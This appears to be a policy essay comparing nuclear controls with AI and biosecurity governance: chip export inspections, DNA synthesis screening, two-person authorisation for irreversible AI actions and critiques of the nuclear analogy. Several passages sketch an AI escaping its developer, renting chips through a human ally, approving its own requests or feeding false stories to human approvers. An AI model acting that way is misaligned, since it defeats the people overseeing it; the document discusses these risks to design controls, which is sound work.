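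Chip inspections could be weaker than nuclear ones. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that a March 2026 version of the bill lists "periodic" inspections as one option and doesn't require them to be random or unannounced. With enough notice, an operator could hide unauthorised machines or borrow chips to replace missing ones. Rehman has no legal training and was reading an earlier draft, but nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits to make such concealment harder.

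A location check would also not show what a chip is doing. The American rules are meant to keep computing power from China and more than 20 other places, and they bar customers based on where their owners are headquartered. An AI that had escaped its developer's control might already be running in an approved data centre in Virginia. It could rent more chips through an American company that a human ally had registered. To stop that, data centres would have to watch for suspicious activity by ordinary customers too.

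### When fewer chips are enough

Chip controls weaken as developers learn to do more with less computing power. Controls on plutonium don't weaken in this way, because no improvement in software reduces the amount needed for a chain reaction.

Better training methods would weaken the 750-chip limit over time. A group of 750 H100s would have needed more than three years to match what Meta's 16,384 did in 54 days of training Llama 3. If better methods halved the computing power needed each year, 750 chips could do the same training in 54 days after about four and a half years. The halving rate is an assumption, but any steady improvement would eventually have this effect. A developer willing to train for longer than 54 days could start sooner.

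Better methods also help companies with many chips, so export controls could still keep a rival behind the leaders. This would be useful if the danger came from having the most capable AI, but much less useful if the danger began at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide someone through making a pathogen, because everyone would eventually reach that level with the chips they were allowed to have.

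### Screening DNA orders

A supplier that screens DNA orders compares each requested sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. If it finds a match, someone has to decide whether the order is legitimate, because a customer such as a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to want part of a dangerous virus.

The American government first published voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010. It later made screening a condition of federal research funding, but a 2025 executive order overturned that requirement and left the future of screening uncertain, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

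A replacement policy came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also send test orders to check that the screening works. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

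The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions set by NIST. The government is phasing in all these requirements and expects them to be fully in force by October 2027.

Screening by comparison may miss a new sequence that does the same harm as a known one. An American standard was due to change on 13 October to require suppliers to judge sequences by what they do as well as by what they resemble. Less than two weeks before that date, the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026). The November policy makes NIST responsible for maintaining the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying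 them.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories or suppliers that serve only private customers. Several experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) call it real progress but list other weaknesses. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it applies only in the United States and leaves older benchtop machines in use. Scientists can also alter organisms without ordering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get enough money to do all its new work in time.

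Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to private customers. One, introduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and require audits, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Congress had not passed either bill when NTI wrote in mid-November, and NTI hoped for a combined version early in the next Congress. Large American suppliers support such a law because they now compete with companies that save money by not screening.

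The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screened and that each caught 90 per cent of dangerous orders. A dangerous order sent to a random supplier would have a 72 per cent chance of being caught. If suppliers only refused the orders they caught, someone who tried five suppliers would have an 81 per cent chance of getting the order filled (1 − 0.72⁵). If suppliers also reported every order they caught, and the police acted at once, that chance would fall to 28 per cent.

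This is why reporting to the authorities matters so much, and why Joshua and colleagues do not want published information to reveal which suppliers might let an order through.

### Human authorisation for irreversible actions

Nuclear forces also provide a model for controlling what an AI does. Rob Maness, a retired US Air Force colonel who wrote nuclear war plans, proposes in Townhall that a named person should remain accountable for the most dangerous AI systems. He also wants approval by two people for any action whose harm would be irreversible, a record of what the system did, thorough testing before use, and a legal power to shut the system down. The article is an opinion piece, and Maness is a former Senate candidate who wants America to win the AI race. He gives no evidence that dual control would work for AI, though he has practical experience of institutions that rely on it.

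An AI that ran a chemical plant, for example, could prepare an emergency release of gas but not open the valve. The valve would stay locked until two employees had each used a physical key. The lock would have to be separate from any computer the AI could change, or the AI might approve its own request.

Requiring two employees to act together would stop an AI from acting alone, and one careless or corrupt employee from helping it. It would protect much less against a false story that convinced both employees, just as two missile officers will probably launch if they receive the same convincing order. The second employee should therefore get information from a separate source, such as a gauge that the AI does not control, and have enough time to read it.

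Approval also takes labour. If an AI made 1,000 requests a day and two people spent five minutes on each, the checks would take 167 hours a day, or the work of about 21 full-time employees. People who approved hundreds of harmless requests would probably stop reading them carefully, much as the guards at Y-12 stopped responding to alarms. The requirement would work better for a short list of rare actions, such as publishing a model's weights, releasing a dangerous chemical or giving an AI control of a power grid.

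American policy already requires human action to carry out a nuclear launch order, and Trump and Xi's reported understanding would apply a looser version of this requirement to major military operations. Under the DNA policy, by contrast, a screening program rather than a person authorises each job on a benchtop synthesiser.

### Keeping people in physical jobs

Governments could also stop machines from fully taking over some kinds of physical work. Lee's 2023 essay suggested something similar, according to a reader who objected to the cost. Such a policy might require that humans install the chips in large data centres, maintain power stations or load dangerous materials in laboratories. An AI would then still need human help even after robots could do the work.

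The wages are the easiest cost to estimate. Keeping 300,000 people in jobs that machines could do, at $60,000 each, would cost $18 billion a year. The lost production could cost much more, because robots can work at night and in places too dangerous for people. A country that limited their use could also fall behind its rivals, and workers would have to keep doing dangerous jobs.

A company that voluntarily kept its staff would be at a disadvantage, like a DNA supplier that pays for screening when its competitors do not. A law could solve this within one country, but competition between countries would remain. Governments would also have to resist years of pressure from companies with good robots and few accidents.

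Requiring people's permission would cost much less than requiring their labour. One engineer with a key could prevent a fully automated factory from restarting after a shutdown. But an engineer who had never run the factory by hand might not know when to refuse, and could not keep it running without the AI. Manual backups and regular practice would preserve some of that skill, and would cost more than a key but far less than giving up automation.

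American measures on AI and biotechnology have barely begun to control robots themselves. In October the US Treasury proposed limiting American investment in certain foreign technologies, including laboratory robots and remotely operated laboratories, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* (2026). This could slow the development of automated laboratories in rival countries, but it would not require that people do any of the work in a laboratory. The proposed rule was still open for comment in early December.

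### The case against a nuclear model

Some critics think the nuclear comparison does more harm than good. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a bomb. Strict controls on AI would therefore deprive far more people of something useful than controls on weapons-grade uranium do. A hospital, for example, has no use for such uranium but may have many uses for a capable AI. Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear power stations can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, while the same AI model can help design either a medicine or a poison.

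AI Frontiers also argues that AI has no equivalent of fissile material. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them, and Chinese companies may learn to make comparable ones. It compares non-proliferation to a cartel, which fails once outsiders can get the product elsewhere. Export controls therefore delay competitors for a while, and governments need a plan for using that time.

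The remaining objection is that AI has no obvious threshold for a treaty to enforce. Having even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, but AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence might create such a threshold, but considers the idea unproven.

These arguments are strong against restricting AI in general, but less convincing against controls on a few dangerous steps. Screening orders for viral DNA or requiring a second key for a chemical valve doesn't prevent a hospital from using AI. AI Frontiers prefers to work through bodies like the US drug regulator and the international aviation organisation, but these rely mostly on being able to punish companies and governments that break the rules, and a rogue AI would have no licence to revoke. Extra time could also be very valuable if researchers used it to make AI systems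 safer, even if a rival eventually caught up.

Klyman and Piliero suggest limiting how governments use AI where it is impossible to limit who has it. In the Cold War, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict dangerous manoeuvres by their ships without giving up any ships. Klyman and Piliero accept that chip controls could limit who builds the most advanced models, but they would focus on agreed rules of behaviour.

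### Making technologies easier to control

Whether a technology can be controlled depends partly on how people build it. *Governability-By-Design* (C.K., 2025) argues that the world was lucky with uranium. Uranium for power stations needs far less enrichment than uranium for weapons, so inspectors can tell much about a country's intentions from how far it enriches. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used this difference by limiting enrichment to 3.67 per cent, a level suited to power stations.

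The line between uranium for power stations and uranium for bombs is less clear than C.K. suggests. Enriching uranium for a power station already takes more than half the work of enriching it for a bomb, which is one reason inspectors also track low-enriched fuel. Countries can also avoid enrichment altogether by making plutonium in a reactor, as the United States did for the Nagasaki bomb. Still, inspectors can measure the difference in enrichment, and C.K. wants engineers to deliberately create similar differences in new technologies.

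One objection is that anyone with enough influence to make a technology controllable could make it safe instead. C.K. replies that making a technology controllable may be easier than making it safe, partly because its developers can then take part in governing it, although they might also bend the rules in their own favour. A feature that makes a technology controllable can also support many later rules. The harder problem is knowing which features will be useful. The scientists who built the first atomic bombs could not have known that satellites would help find enrichment plants.

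Benchtop DNA synthesisers that block unauthorised jobs are a practical example. Chips whose location can be verified would be another, and robot makers could fit an off switch that software cannot override. These features would make some of the inputs in the table easier to detect or control, which partly answers the objection that AI has no natural equivalent of uranium.

However, manufacturers have to include such features before they sell the product. The American DNA policy encourages them to buy back or exchange older synthesisers but does not require it, so laboratories can keep using machines without the new lock. Developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.
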